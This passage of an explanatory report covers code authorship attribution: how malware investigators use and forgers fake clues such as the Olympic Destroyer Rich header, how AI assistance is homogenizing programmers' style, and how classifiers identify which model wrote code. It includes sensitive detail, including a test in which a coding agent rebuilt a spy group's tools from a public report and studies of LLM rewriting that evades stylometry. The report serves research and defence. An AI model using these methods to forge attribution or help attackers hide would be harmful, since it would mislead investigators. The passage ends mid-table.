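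A path can also contain a username, and Stevens (2017), in *PE files and debug info*, describes using it to track malware makers. Security Risk Advisors warns in *PDBlaster* that attackers can easily change the path, so it is more useful for grouping samples than for identifying their makers.

Software can combine such clues. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a system with two trained classifiers for each of several known groups. The system tries the classifiers in order of reliability, assigns the sample to the first group whose classifier accepts it, and gives no answer if none does. On the main dataset of 12 groups, features drawn from the text inside the files worked better than the other feature sets tested. The labels came from earlier expert judgements, so the classifiers would have learned any mistakes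 in them.

Letting the system decline to answer addresses the open-set problem. In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups that the classifiers had never seen, and the system declined to answer for 94% of those samples. The researchers report a precision of 92%, but this seems to apply to samples from the groups the system had learned. Out of 1,000 samples in this test, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the system would wrongly name a group for about 52 of them. Even if it named the right group for all of the other 130, only about 71% of its answers would be correct.

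### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics. Researchers called it Olympic Destroyer and soon found code in it that resembled several groups' work. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that the overlaps gave many leads but no firm answer, and that somebody might have mixed them on purpose.

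The strongest lead pointed to Lazarus, a group that investigators have linked to North Korea. It came from the Rich header, an undocumented block of compiler metadata near the start of most Windows programs. Microsoft's linker writes the block when it joins a program's compiled parts into one file. The block lists the tools that made the parts, their version numbers and how many parts each tool produced. The security company Kaspersky found that the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer had an identical header to malware from BlueNoroff, a branch of Lazarus. According to SecurityWeek, no other file in Kaspersky's database had that header.

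Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the file and published the results on its blog, Securelist. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft development package from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers rebuilt almost the same program with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a BlueNoroff file to mislead investigators.

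Kaspersky also found another copy of the wiper with a genuine header. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang, and the attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky suspects they were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

Kaspersky has given different accounts of how close it came to being fooled. The Securelist post describes the match as too good to be true from the start, while Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* describes a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, which the researchers later revisited. In October 2020 the British government blamed Russia for the attack, in a statement cited by *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

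The Olympics hack supports a less gloomy view of attribution than that of the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk, who told reporters, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). The forgery failed because the header did not match the code. To avoid this, an attacker has to make every trace agree, which a more careful forger could have done here by building the wiper with Visual Studio 6. So a clue that agrees with all the others is better evidence than a striking one on its own, but it still isn't proof.

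### How AI-written code affects each clue

Reused code probably loses the most value as evidence of authorship. Malware developers used to keep a working routine because writing another took time, and analysts could follow it from one attack to the next. A model can write a new version in seconds. Nozomi Networks' *Artificial Intelligence in Modern Cybersecurity* predicts that AI-made tools will lack the stable fingerprints investigators have used to group samples, although this is a security vendor's forecast rather than a measured result.

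Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues (2026), writing for the security company Bitdefender in *APT36*, describe a Pakistan-based group of that name that mainly targets the Indian government. The group was using AI to produce new malware variants every day, in languages including Nim, Zig, Crystal, Rust and Go. Some of these are so rare that security products have had little exposure to them. Switching languages used to take a developer weeks of learning. Switching also defeats most comparisons of machine code, because each language's compiler arranges instructions differently and adds its own supporting code.

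Two programs in different languages can have the same design. The researchers found one tool in Crystal and another in Zig with nearly identical commands and message formats, and concluded that the group had converted one into the other. An analyst who compared only the machine instructions would probably have missed the connection.

Bitdefender linked the campaign to APT36 with medium confidence, and the new AI-written code did little to support that link. The main evidence was a loader (a program that launches other malware) that had appeared in older campaigns, along with the group's usual mix of public and commercial hacking tools. If APT36 had also replaced the loader and tools, the researchers would have had to rely more on its choice of victims.

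The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 AI-assisted malware files between February 2025 and February 2026 and linked only 1.4% of them, about 300, to known groups. It argues that a state-backed team and an amateur who use the same model will produce code with the same quirks, so those quirks no longer distinguish skilled attackers from unskilled ones. This rate doesn't measure how much AI has weakened attribution, because Arctic Wolf gives no matching figure for malware that people wrote unaided. The company also thinks most of the files came from unknown or less skilled people, who would have had few earlier programs for analysts to compare.

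Collections like this may not represent real attacks either. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples that used AI in some way and found only 12 of them on customers' protected computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

Language can still help identify who built a program. Arctic Wolf could sort samples into Russian, Turkish, Indonesian and other clusters by the wording of comments, names and messages. Compilation removes the comments but keeps the messages. In the interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), the malware analyst Lindsay Kaye mentions uniformly worded log messages, good spelling and emojis as signs of AI that can survive compilation. Bitdefender found such emojis in APT36's Rust programs. The emojis suggest that a model wrote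 the code, but they don't help identify the operator.

Build paths, timestamps and compiler metadata depend on the computer that compiles the program, so they can still lead to the operator even if a model wrote every line. Two of APT36's Rust tools contained the folder name `C:\Users\kumar`. Bitdefender suspects that the group planted this common Hindu name to implicate somebody in India. Even if it did, the shared folder name connects the two tools to each other. Another of the group's programs had an obviously false build date in 1981. Agents may also weaken this kind of evidence, because if one compiles the program on a rented cloud machine, the path will describe that machine instead of the operator's.

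AI also makes forgery easier. Flores, Huq and colleagues, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, tested this at the security company Trend Micro. They gave a published report on an espionage group called Earth Alux to a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked it to recreate the group's tools. The agent wrote a version in Python and then one in C. Both resembled the original tools as far as the report described them, but turning the code into working malware would still have taken expertise.

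Whoever forged the Olympic Destroyer header needed a real BlueNoroff file and knowledge of an undocumented format, but a copycat with an AI model may need only a detailed blog post. Trend Micro's researchers still want companies to publish such reports, because defenders benefit more than attackers do. They advise analysts to compare the attacker's aims, victims and infrastructure as well as the code. Unpublished details are harder to copy, so a match on one deserves more weight than a match on anything in a public report.

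## How AI assistance makes programmers' code more alike

A compiler strips much of a programmer's style from finished source code, but an AI assistant can keep that style out from the start, because it chooses much of the wording and many programmers use the same few models. Several research teams have looked for this effect in public code, and most found that programmers' code has grown more alike, though some habits have persisted much more than others.

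### Delegated and retained choices

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, attributes the difference to what programmers specify when they ask a model for code. The choices they specify stay as varied as the programmers themselves, while the choices they leave open converge on the model's defaults. For instance, a programmer might ask for a particular forecasting algorithm without saying how to load the data or what to name the variables.

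*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews research finding that models systematically prefer certain programming languages and libraries, and that they tend to pick popular libraries over lesser-known ones that do the same job. Zhang and colleagues, cited there, found that models sometimes swap one cloud service for another in existing code without being asked. So an AI edit may replace even a choice that a programmer made by hand.

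Burtch's explanation can be turned into a forecast for the features that stylometry counts.

| Feature | Who usually decides | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation, spacing, position of braces | The model, or a formatter | Fades |
| Names of variables and functions | The model | Fades |
| Routine calls, such as loading or plotting data | The model | Fades |
| Choice of library | The model, unless the programmer names one | Mostly fades |
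| Kind of loop, depth of nesting | The model | Probably fades |
| Main algorithm | The programmer, if the result depends on it | Lasts |
| Numbers and text specific to the task, such as file names | The programmer, or the task itself | Lasts |
| Purpose and features of the program | The programmer | Lasts |

This makes stylometry harder, because more than half of the features in the 2015 Code Jam classifier were lexical, and most features of that kind should become less distinctive. The last two rows help little, because they reflect the task as much as the person.

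### What the number 42 shows

The clearest example of a delegated choice is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Setting a seed lets other people reproduce a result, and programmers generally treat the number itself as unimportant. Many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

Burtch examined 61,565 Python programs that 28,926 people published between 2019 and mid-2026 for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. About 41% of the programs set a random seed. Among these, the share using 42 as the seed rose from about 42% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 91.9% in May 2026. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and it rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, going by the regression results. (Burtch's text gives the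 later rate as 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the increase over the earlier rate.) In a separate sample of machine-learning code on GitHub, the share passed 70% in early 2026.

Information gain, which the Code Jam team used to select features, can measure what an analyst loses. When 42% of people used 42 as their seed, checking the seed gave an average of 0.98 bits, almost the maximum for a yes-or-no question. With 92% using it, the same check gives 0.41 bits. These figures assume that each programmer either always uses 42 or never does, and that the Kaggle shares hold for programmers in general.

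Individual programmers differ greatly from that average. Learning that a programmer uses 42 now gives only 0.12 bits of information, because nearly everybody does. Learning that a programmer uses some other number gives 3.6 bits, up from 0.8 in 2022, because it narrows the field to 8% of people instead of 58%. Convergence therefore makes most programmers harder to tell apart but makes those who keep their own habits easier to identify.

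### Wording and approach on Kaggle

A seed is one small detail, so Burtch also measured the distance between whole programs in two ways. The first captures how a program is written by counting words, symbols and adjacent pairs of them, giving more weight to rare ones. The second captures the program's approach using an embedding model, which converts each program into a list of numbers so that programs that do similar things get similar lists.

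To check that the measures differ, Burtch built 25 artificial programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five naming schemes. Programs that shared only a method were 0.75 apart in wording and 0.03 in approach, while programs that shared only a naming scheme were 0.10 apart in wording and 0.27 in approach.

Burtch then removed comments, hid the seed values and measured the distance between programs entered in the same contest. The wording distance was flat until ChatGPT's release, then began to fall from 0.78 by about 0.0017 a month, which adds up to a drop of roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. The approach distance did not change significantly.

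Approaches may have become less varied, even though the change was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the trend runs from a small rise in variety to a fall of 0.0021 a month, which would be steeper than the fall for wording. Burtch also trained a detector to spot comments written in a model's style. Contests with more of these comments had more similar wording and approaches, though the association with approaches was about half as strong. There is good evidence that wording has converged, but approaches have probably converged less and may not have converged at all.

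The breakdown by type of code fits the forecast in the table. Variable names, library names, the names of settings inside function calls, and routine calls for loading, handling and plotting data became more alike. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, and the numbers and text that programmers passed to functions, did not become more alike. Burtch put loop keywords and operators into a leftover category, so the forecast for loops and nesting remains untested.

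Programs that were already conventional converged the most, while the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before. This is consistent with the arithmetic on seeds, and a programmer with strong habits may therefore remain identifiable among peers who have lost theirs.

The trend could have come entirely from newcomers who rely heavily on AI, so Burtch looked only at people who had published on Kaggle before ChatGPT and compared each person's later work with their earlier work. By the first half of 2026, their wording had still moved closer to that of other contestants, by 0.032, but their approach had not. Although the result for wording is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), it is the best evidence that AI assistance changes the code of people who already had a style.

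Approaches may also converge more elsewhere than on Kaggle, where contestants win by finding something that others have missed and so have a reason to keep control of the method. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where a developer may care that a bug is fixed but not how. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) gives weak evidence of this from a course in which most students included AI-generated code in their assignments. Most submissions fell into one large cluster of similar programs, with smaller clusters of stronger, unusual or faulty ones. But the clusters were only weakly separated, and students doing the same assignment would write fairly similar programs anyway.

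Professional developers now delegate a lot of work to AI agents. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. No person intervened in 58% of them. When someone did, the median was two rounds of exchange, often over small, specific requests. Some developers added their own commits, which would restore a little of their style.

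### Naming habits on GitHub

Much of the evidence of who wrote a piece of code is in its names, and two teams have tracked naming outside contests. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, used about 1.1 million public GitHub repositories in six programming languages, all created between 2015 and September 2025. They described each repository by 27 features, calculating nine measures, such as average name length or the share of one-letter names, separately for functions, parameters and variables. They then measured how much repositories created in the same quarter differed on these features.

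In Python, the average distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In the other five languages, the newest repositories were also more alike than those just before them, but the earlier trends differed. JavaScript names converged before AI assistants were common, then diverged again. TypeScript names grew more varied for years before their variety fell sharply. AI is a plausible cause of the recent drop in all six languages, but naming fashions clearly change for other reasons too.

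Tamura and Tsugawa also compared repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool, such as Claude or Copilot, with repositories whose messages did not. Python function names averaged 16.0 characters in the repositories that mentioned AI and 13.7 in the others. Names in the repositories that mentioned AI also followed each language's usual pattern more closely. In Python, 80% of function names joined words with underscores (`count_above`), compared with 73% in the others. In Java, 86% marked each new word with a capital letter (`countAbove`), compared with 78%. Models seem to strengthen each language's existing convention rather than apply one naming style across languages.

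The comparison can't prove that AI caused the differences. A commit message may mention Claude because the program connects to Claude, and many developers use AI without saying so.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, found a similar shift in 22,074 repositories that accompany scientific papers. The share of Python function names with underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. They note that some trends in their data began before language models were widely used, and C and C++ code showed fewer clear changes.

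People who work together still name things alike. Tamura and Tsugawa linked two GitHub users if both had submitted changes to the same repository, producing a network of about nine million people. In five of the six languages, repositories whose owners were directly linked used more similar names than repositories whose owners were two or three steps apart. Rust showed no clear pattern. The difference persisted in recent years, even as names converged overall.

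An analyst might therefore still link a program to a group of collaborators when the names in its code no longer identify one member. This would be a weak lead, because the style was measured for a whole repository, which several people may have written, and because collaborators often work on similar software.

### Long-lived projects that did not converge

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, reached a different result. They followed 50 established open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, that had started to use coding agents. For each project, they compared functions from 2021 with functions added by 2024 and by 2026. They scored pairs of functions for similarity in wording and structure, and separately for similarity in behaviour.

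Similarity fell in Java. The typical project's score for wording and structure was about 0.04 lower in both later periods, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the two measures of behaviour fell by about 0.05. No change in Python was statistically significant, though similarity in wording and structure came close to a significant rise between 2024 and 2026 (P = 0.063).

These findings count against any general claim that AI makes all code more alike. They conflict less with the Kaggle and GitHub studies than they seem to, because Marchezan and colleagues compared functions inside the same project. If ten projects each had a consistent house style and AI moved them all to one shared style, the functions within each project would be as similar as before, but the style differences between projects would disappear. Attribution depends on differences between people or projects, which is closer to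 what Burtch, and Tamura and Tsugawa, measured.

The method also makes the older code look more uniform. For 2021 the researchers used every function in a project, about 20,000 on average, but for the later periods they used only new functions, about 2,000. They compared each function with its 20 closest matches. Those 20 are the closest 0.1% of the 2021 functions but the closest 1% of the later ones, so the 2021 matches would score higher even if nobody's habits had changed. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It could explain some of the fall in Java, and it could be hiding a rise in Python.

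The choice of projects also matters. Kaggle entries and new repositories start from an empty file, where a model's defaults have the most influence. The 50 projects, by contrast, were each at least five years old, with more than 1,000 commits and several main contributors, so an agent had plenty of existing code to imitate. Many projects now keep an AGENTS.md file of standing instructions for agents. Marchezan and colleagues suggest that such files may lead agents to follow a project's own conventions in new code, though they did not test this.

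Written instructions could work as a new kind of style. A person who gives an agent the same rules in every project, as VoidLink's developer did with written coding standards, makes choices that the agent would otherwise make. Unusual rules might make all of that person's code recognizable, but rules downloaded from a popular template would leave the same traits in the code of everyone who used it.

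### When a model rewrites code that a person wrote

Many programmers write a draft and then ask a model to improve it. Xu and colleagues tested how much of the draft remains. They took contest solutions that people had submitted before 2020 and gave six models two tasks: solve the problem from its description alone, or revise the person's working solution. They measured how much vocabulary each result shared with the person's code, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions.

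| Language | Model wrote from scratch | Model revised the person's code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.21–0.27 | 0.50–0.85 |
| C and C++ | 0.28–0.32 | 0.53–0.80 |

Revised code stayed much closer to the original with every model. Code that a person drafted and a model polished should therefore keep more of that person's style than code a model wrote from a request. How much it keeps varies a lot with the model. Shared vocabulary does not by itself identify the author, since many people would have used some of the surviving words.

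Other researchers have asked models to disguise code and then tested whether a classifier could still attribute it. The published experiments mostly used models that are now several generations old, so their results may not hold for current ones. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite Java code from GitHub. Their classifier identified the right source for 95% of the unaltered files, about 76% of GPT-3.5's versions and about 71% of GPT-4's.

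Rewriting also broke many of the programs. The researchers put 80 rewritten versions back into their original projects, and 46 (58%) compiled and passed the projects' tests. Only eight of the 80 both worked and misled the classifier.

The experiment was small, with 160 rewritten versions of ten files. Its classifier learned to recognise repositories rather than people, so it may have relied on class names and subject matter. That could explain why it was hard to disguise the code and keep it working. The names that help to identify a project are often ones the rest of the project needs, and many of the failures came from changes to class names, function names or data types. Contest programs don't depend on the rest of a project, which may be why rewriting hid their authors from GPT-4o much more often in the test by Choi, Tan and colleagues.

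Current coding agents compile their changes, run the tests and repair what fails, so broken programs are probably a much smaller obstacle now. Newer evidence exists for text, which doesn't have to compile. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build a short profile of an author's style from a few samples and then rewrite blog posts and reviews to remove that style. The F1 score of attribution, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, fell by 60–70%, and the texts kept their meaning and readability.

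Rewriting code with AI can also point an investigator to the wrong person. In *Attributing ChatGPT-Transformed Synthetic Code*, Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues trained classifiers on the Code Jam entries of 204 people a year for three years. They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, rewrite programs 50 times each, and used the classifiers to predict which of the 204 people had written the results. Half of the starting programs came from ChatGPT and half from a single contestant in each year.

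The classifier attributed the 50 versions of any one program to at most 12 contestants, and usually to far fewer. In the 2017 data, it attributed 1,234 of the 1,600 rewritten programs, or 77%, to one contestant. In the 2018 data, it attributed two thirds to three contestants.

When an AI model wrote the program, a classifier that must choose from a list of programmers will pick the one whose code is most like the model's. In a real case, that person could be accused of writing a program they had never seen. This risk grows as more people's code resembles a model's, because the program then matches more of them equally well.

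### The test that nobody seems to have run

For an investigator, the most important question is whether analysts who could identify a programmer from code written before 2022 can still do so after that person starts using an agent. None of these experiments tests this, and there appears to be no published test. Burtch's analysis of experienced Kaggle contestants comes closest because it followed the same people across the change, but it measured how similar their code was to other people's and did not try to pick the right author from a list.

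The similarity of programmers' code does not always predict how well a classifier can identify who wrote it. A programmer's code may become more like everybody else's and still keep one or two consistent oddities that are enough for a classifier. It may also remain different from other people's code but vary so much between sessions that the classifier finds no stable pattern.

A proper test would need dated code by the same people from before and after they adopted agents, and a comparison group who kept writing by hand, because style also changes without agents. Each person would have to have worked on different projects in the two periods, or the classifier could succeed by recognising the project rather than the person. The Linux kernel's long public history, which Ravich and Fire used, would be a good place to look for suitable developers.

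A comparison group of human-written code is hard to assemble, because AI may have helped write code that looks human. *AgenTag* (2026), which studies how to recognise agents' work, examined 6,618 pull requests that counted as human because a person's account had submitted them. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit evidence of AI, such as a commit trailer naming a tool. The true figure is probably higher, since a developer may have deleted such a line or it may never have been added.

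If an analyst can name the right author for 66% of hand-written files, as GPT-4o did among 500 people on GitHub, agents could lower that accuracy considerably. In the Copilot sample, 58% of a programmer's files came from an agent with no human intervention. If stylometry is useless for those files, the analyst would be right for roughly 28% of all files. That estimate is too high if the other 42% are harder to attribute than fully hand-written code. It may be too low if personal instructions and a habitual choice of tools leave some trace in the agent's files. Only a test could show which error is larger.

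### A gain for people who need anonymity

Programmers who write tools for evading censorship or surveillance, or who build websites for protest movements, can be in danger if a government identifies them. Before language models, they had to change their coding habits by hand, use a tool that made their code hard to maintain, or accept the risk. Now an AI assistant removes some of the evidence of who wrote the code during ordinary work, both for these programmers and for people who write malware.

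AI assistance does not make all programmers equally anonymous. Somebody who publishes AI-written code today may already have years of hand-written code online, which investigators can still attribute. The provider of a hosted model also has a record of the request, so it may be able to identify a programmer whom the public cannot. Programmers who distrust AI and keep writing everything by hand, as some of those with the most to fear from being identified may well do, will stand out more as other programmers' individual styles fade.

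## Identifying the model that generated a piece of code

When an AI assistant replaces a programmer's style with its own, an analyst can try to identify the assistant instead of the programmer. In laboratory studies, some classifiers identify the correct model more than 95% of the time. But this kind of classifier does badly on unfamiliar code, and even a correct result identifies only a tool that many people use.

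### Why models have habits

Models from different companies write code differently, even though they are trained on much the same public code. Bisztray and colleagues suspect that the differences come mostly from later training, when a company tunes the model on examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. A slight preference at this stage, say for explaining each step, would affect every program the model writes afterwards. Outsiders can't check this against the companies' data, but even closely related models differ. When the team had two OpenAI models write a program that prints one line of text, GPT-4o added two comments and GPT-4.1 added none.

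These preferences determine the details that a request leaves open. The model's answers vary between attempts because the software picks among likely words partly at random, but its preferred choices recur.

*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote to solve the same puzzles. ChatGPT's programs were typically the longest and had the fewest comments, while Qwen's were the shortest. Claude tended to use long, descriptive names. In Java, DeepSeek and Qwen used underscores in names more often than the other two, although Java programmers normally avoid them.

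Such habits don't amount to one fixed style, which made early attempts difficult. In *Attributing ChatGPT-generated Source Codes*, Choi and Mohaisen added programs by ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to Code Jam entries by 204 people. They divided the ChatGPT programs into sets of eight and labelled each set as a separate contestant. Even though they counted any of the ChatGPT labels as correct for a ChatGPT program, their classifier recognised only 29% of the model's programs for the 2017 contest and none for 2018, but 75% for 2019. Eight programs per set were probably too few to show what the model's varied output had in common.

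### Learning from samples on demand

An analyst can cheaply get as many code samples from a model as they pay for, but for a person, they have only the code that person has published. Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting an array of a given size, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each wrote a C solution to every task, which produced 32,000 programs for about $350.

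The team then adapted CodeT5+, a language model for code. They kept only the half that reads programs and added a small network that gives a probability for each candidate model. They trained it on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. It correctly distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the time and identified the right model among five from different companies 95.4% of the time. About 2,000 programs per model would have been enough for similar accuracy.

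Comments were the strongest clue in these tests. Removing them lowered another classifier's accuracy on the five models from 93% to 85%. Measures of structure, such as nesting depth, barely affected the simpler classifiers in the two-model test.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, by several of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. The team had 20 models each do 250 web server programming tasks ten times, producing 50,000 programs. Its best classifier identified the correct model 95.8% of the time among five OpenAI models and 88.5% of the time among all 20.

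The researchers then "mangled" the programs with a tool that systematically shortens names. In the faster training runs used for this comparison, accuracy at telling the 20 models apart fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. Accuracy was almost the same on "minified" code, which has no comments or layout.

The two studies are compatible if a classifier relies on comments when they are present and can learn from the program's structure when they are absent, provided that the program is long enough to have much structure. The JavaScript team measured, for example, how similarly pairs of programs passed data from one step to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.40 for programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models. However, as in the formatter experiment on human code, the classifier had trained on code altered in the same way as the code it was tested on.

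Both studies also tested their classifiers largely on tasks that had appeared in training. Each C template occurred about 13 times per model and each JavaScript task ten times, so most tasks would have ended up in both the training and test programs. To check whether this mattered, the JavaScript team tested 500 programs written for new tasks. Accuracy among the five OpenAI models fell by only one or two points, so the classifiers had learned something about the models, at least for code of that kind.

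### Separating the model from the task

A sorting program resembles other sorting programs whoever wrote it, and these similarities can hide the style. Guo and colleagues built a system to remove them. A pretrained code model turns each program into a list of 768 numbers. A second network estimates the part of each number that comes from the task, and the system subtracts it:

style = whole program − task

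Training pushes two quantities down at once:

total error = error in naming the model + 0.2 × difference between the task parts of solutions to the same puzzle

The second term forces the task part to be nearly the same for every model's solution to a puzzle, so whatever distinguishes the models has to stay in the style part, which is the only part the classifier receives.

The dataset contained 91,804 solutions to LeetCode puzzles in C, Go, Java and Python, half of them with comments. The test used 228 puzzles that were not in the training data. The system's F1 score averaged 98.4% across the four models on code with comments and 92.9% on code without.

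A check on the Java programs confirmed that the separation worked. A classifier given only the task part was right 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four models, while one given the style part was right 93.2% of the time. But a classifier given the undivided numbers was right 92.7% of the time, so the subtraction improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that models have styles independent of the puzzle, but weaker evidence that an analyst needs this method to find them.

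Harder puzzles generally made the models easier to tell apart. In mathematics and logic, the F1 score rose from 85% on easy puzzles to 90% on hard ones. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found the same with human contestants.

### Unfamiliar languages, subjects and models

In these tests the classifiers had already been trained on code in the same language, from the same general kind of program and from every candidate model. Guo and colleagues instead trained on three languages and tested on the fourth. On Python code without comments, accuracy was 70% when the system had not trained on Python, compared with 85% when it had. With comments, the system reached 93% without training on Python, presumably because a model writes its comments in much the same English whatever the programming language.

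Changing the subject of the code hurts detection more, according to *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has two million code samples in nine languages, written by people and by 77 models from 11 families. Detectors are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. For the simplest question, whether a person or a machine wrote the code, the detectors trained only on short algorithmic programs in C++, Java and Python.

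| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same languages, same subject | 0.63 |
| New languages, same subject | 0.42 |
| Same languages, new subjects | 0.20 |
| New languages, new subjects | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 over the whole test, so the detectors did worse than chance on new subjects. They had learned clues that mean something different in other kinds of code. Research code often has long explanatory comments, for example, while contest solutions have few. Every detector labeled certain human-written programs as AI, but at least one detector correctly identified each AI-written program. In practice, these false accusations would affect people whose code is unlike the contest entries the detector was trained on.

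Identifying the model family that generated the code was even harder. With 11 families and "human" as possible answers, the best classifier scored 0.33, compared with 0.06 for guessing. The classifiers averaged 0.15 on models from the training data and 0.05 on new models from the same families.

These classifiers had only brief, standard training, because Orel and colleagues wanted to test the benchmark rather than get the highest possible scores. More effort produced better results in a 2026 competition, SemEval Task 13. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, raised the F1 score for telling human from AI code in unfamiliar languages and subjects from the baseline's 0.31 to 0.79. Identifying which of ten model families wrote the code, or whether a human did, remained difficult. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*,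 ranked seventh of 34 teams with a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

The competition also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports that 88.4% of the code for the family question was human-written. The paper's first classifier was 88.4% accurate but had a macro-F1 of 0.086. Always answering "human" would give the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.085, so the classifier had learned almost nothing about the models. Giving more weight to the rare families during training raised its macro-F1 to 0.345. The C and JavaScript studies avoided this problem by using equal numbers of programs from each model, but a real collection of files will not be so balanced.

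Prompting a general-purpose model worked fairly well for identifying human authors, but it doesn't work for identifying which model wrote a piece of code. On Orel and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguished human from AI code better than any trained detector, with a score of 0.62, but it did no better than guessing at identifying the model family.

Models can't reliably recognise even their own code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five commercial models could tell if they had written particular solutions. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a model's own code and to other code, was between 49% and 58%, and guessing gives 50%. When a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, its success depended heavily on how often its own was the longer one. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs after comments and local names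 were removed, which suggests that the code contains evidence of which model wrote it but that a model needs training to use it.

### Why the answer may have to stop at a family

Orel and colleagues argue that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as the number of models grows, and that analysts should aim to identify the family, a group of models with a common architecture and training approach. Classifiers' mistakes partly support this. The JavaScript classifier mostly confused close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found more confusion within families than between them, and in *CoDet-M4* (2025), a classifier confused a fine-tuned model with the model it was made from. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so such near-copies are common.

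But models in the same family don't always write code in a similar style. In the test on 77 models, the best classifier recognised 81% of OpenAI's samples, which came from just GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only 7% of DeepSeek's, which came from a more varied set of models. It attributed more than half of the samples from Google's Gemini to Gemma, another Google family, so it had the wrong family but the right company.

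In the JavaScript data, programs by GPT-4o and GPT-5 were less similar in how they handled data (a score of 0.11) than programs by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini (0.31), even though OpenAI made both GPT models. The narrowest attribution an analyst can usually defend is probably a small group of related releases, such as "GPT-4o or its smaller version", and that requires samples from those exact releases.

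### Updated models, mixed projects and edited code

A classifier goes out of date when a company releases a new model, and the JavaScript team did not test how quickly this happens. Sometimes a model changes without getting a new name. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) explains that a program can request a model by a general name such as "gpt-4o" or by a dated version. Under the general name, the provider can change the model's weights, instructions and safety filters without telling anyone. An analyst can generate unlimited reference samples only while the model is available. Months later, the same name may lead to a different model, or the provider may have withdrawn the old one.

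Many projects also contain code from several models, because developers switch tools and agent software can give parts of a job to different models. These classifiers assign one label to each sample, so an analyst would have to label each file and count the labels. That works well if one model wrote everything, since its label would be by far the most common. Detecting a second model is harder. In a project of 200 files by a single model, a classifier with 88.5% accuracy would assign about 23 files to other models. The analyst could not easily distinguish that from a project in which another model wrote a tenth of the files.

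Human editing removes some clues more easily than others. Anyone can delete comments, which would lower the analyst's score by about five points among the four models in Guo and colleagues' test. Renaming variables seems to have little effect, judging by the mangling results. None of these studies measured what happens when a person restructures a model's program, which is closer to what a careful developer does.

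When code mixed human and AI work, Orel and colleagues' best classifier recognised only 39% of samples as mixed and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. Many of the samples were human programs that a model had rewritten, so the AI-written label left out the person who wrote the original.

An operator can also ask for a different style. The C and JavaScript studies did not test deliberate disguise or imitation. They also did not test the standing instructions that many projects now give their agents, which would override some of the defaults the classifiers learned.

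### What a correct answer is worth

The bits used earlier to measure a single feature can also measure the result of a whole investigation. Picking one of *N* equally likely candidates gives log₂ *N* bits, if the answer is certain to be right. For a classifier with accuracy *a* whose mistakes fall evenly on the other candidates, the average gain is smaller:

information = log₂ *N* + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂ [(1 − *a*) / (*N* − 1)]

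| Task | Candidates | Bits if always right | Accuracy | Bits at that accuracy |
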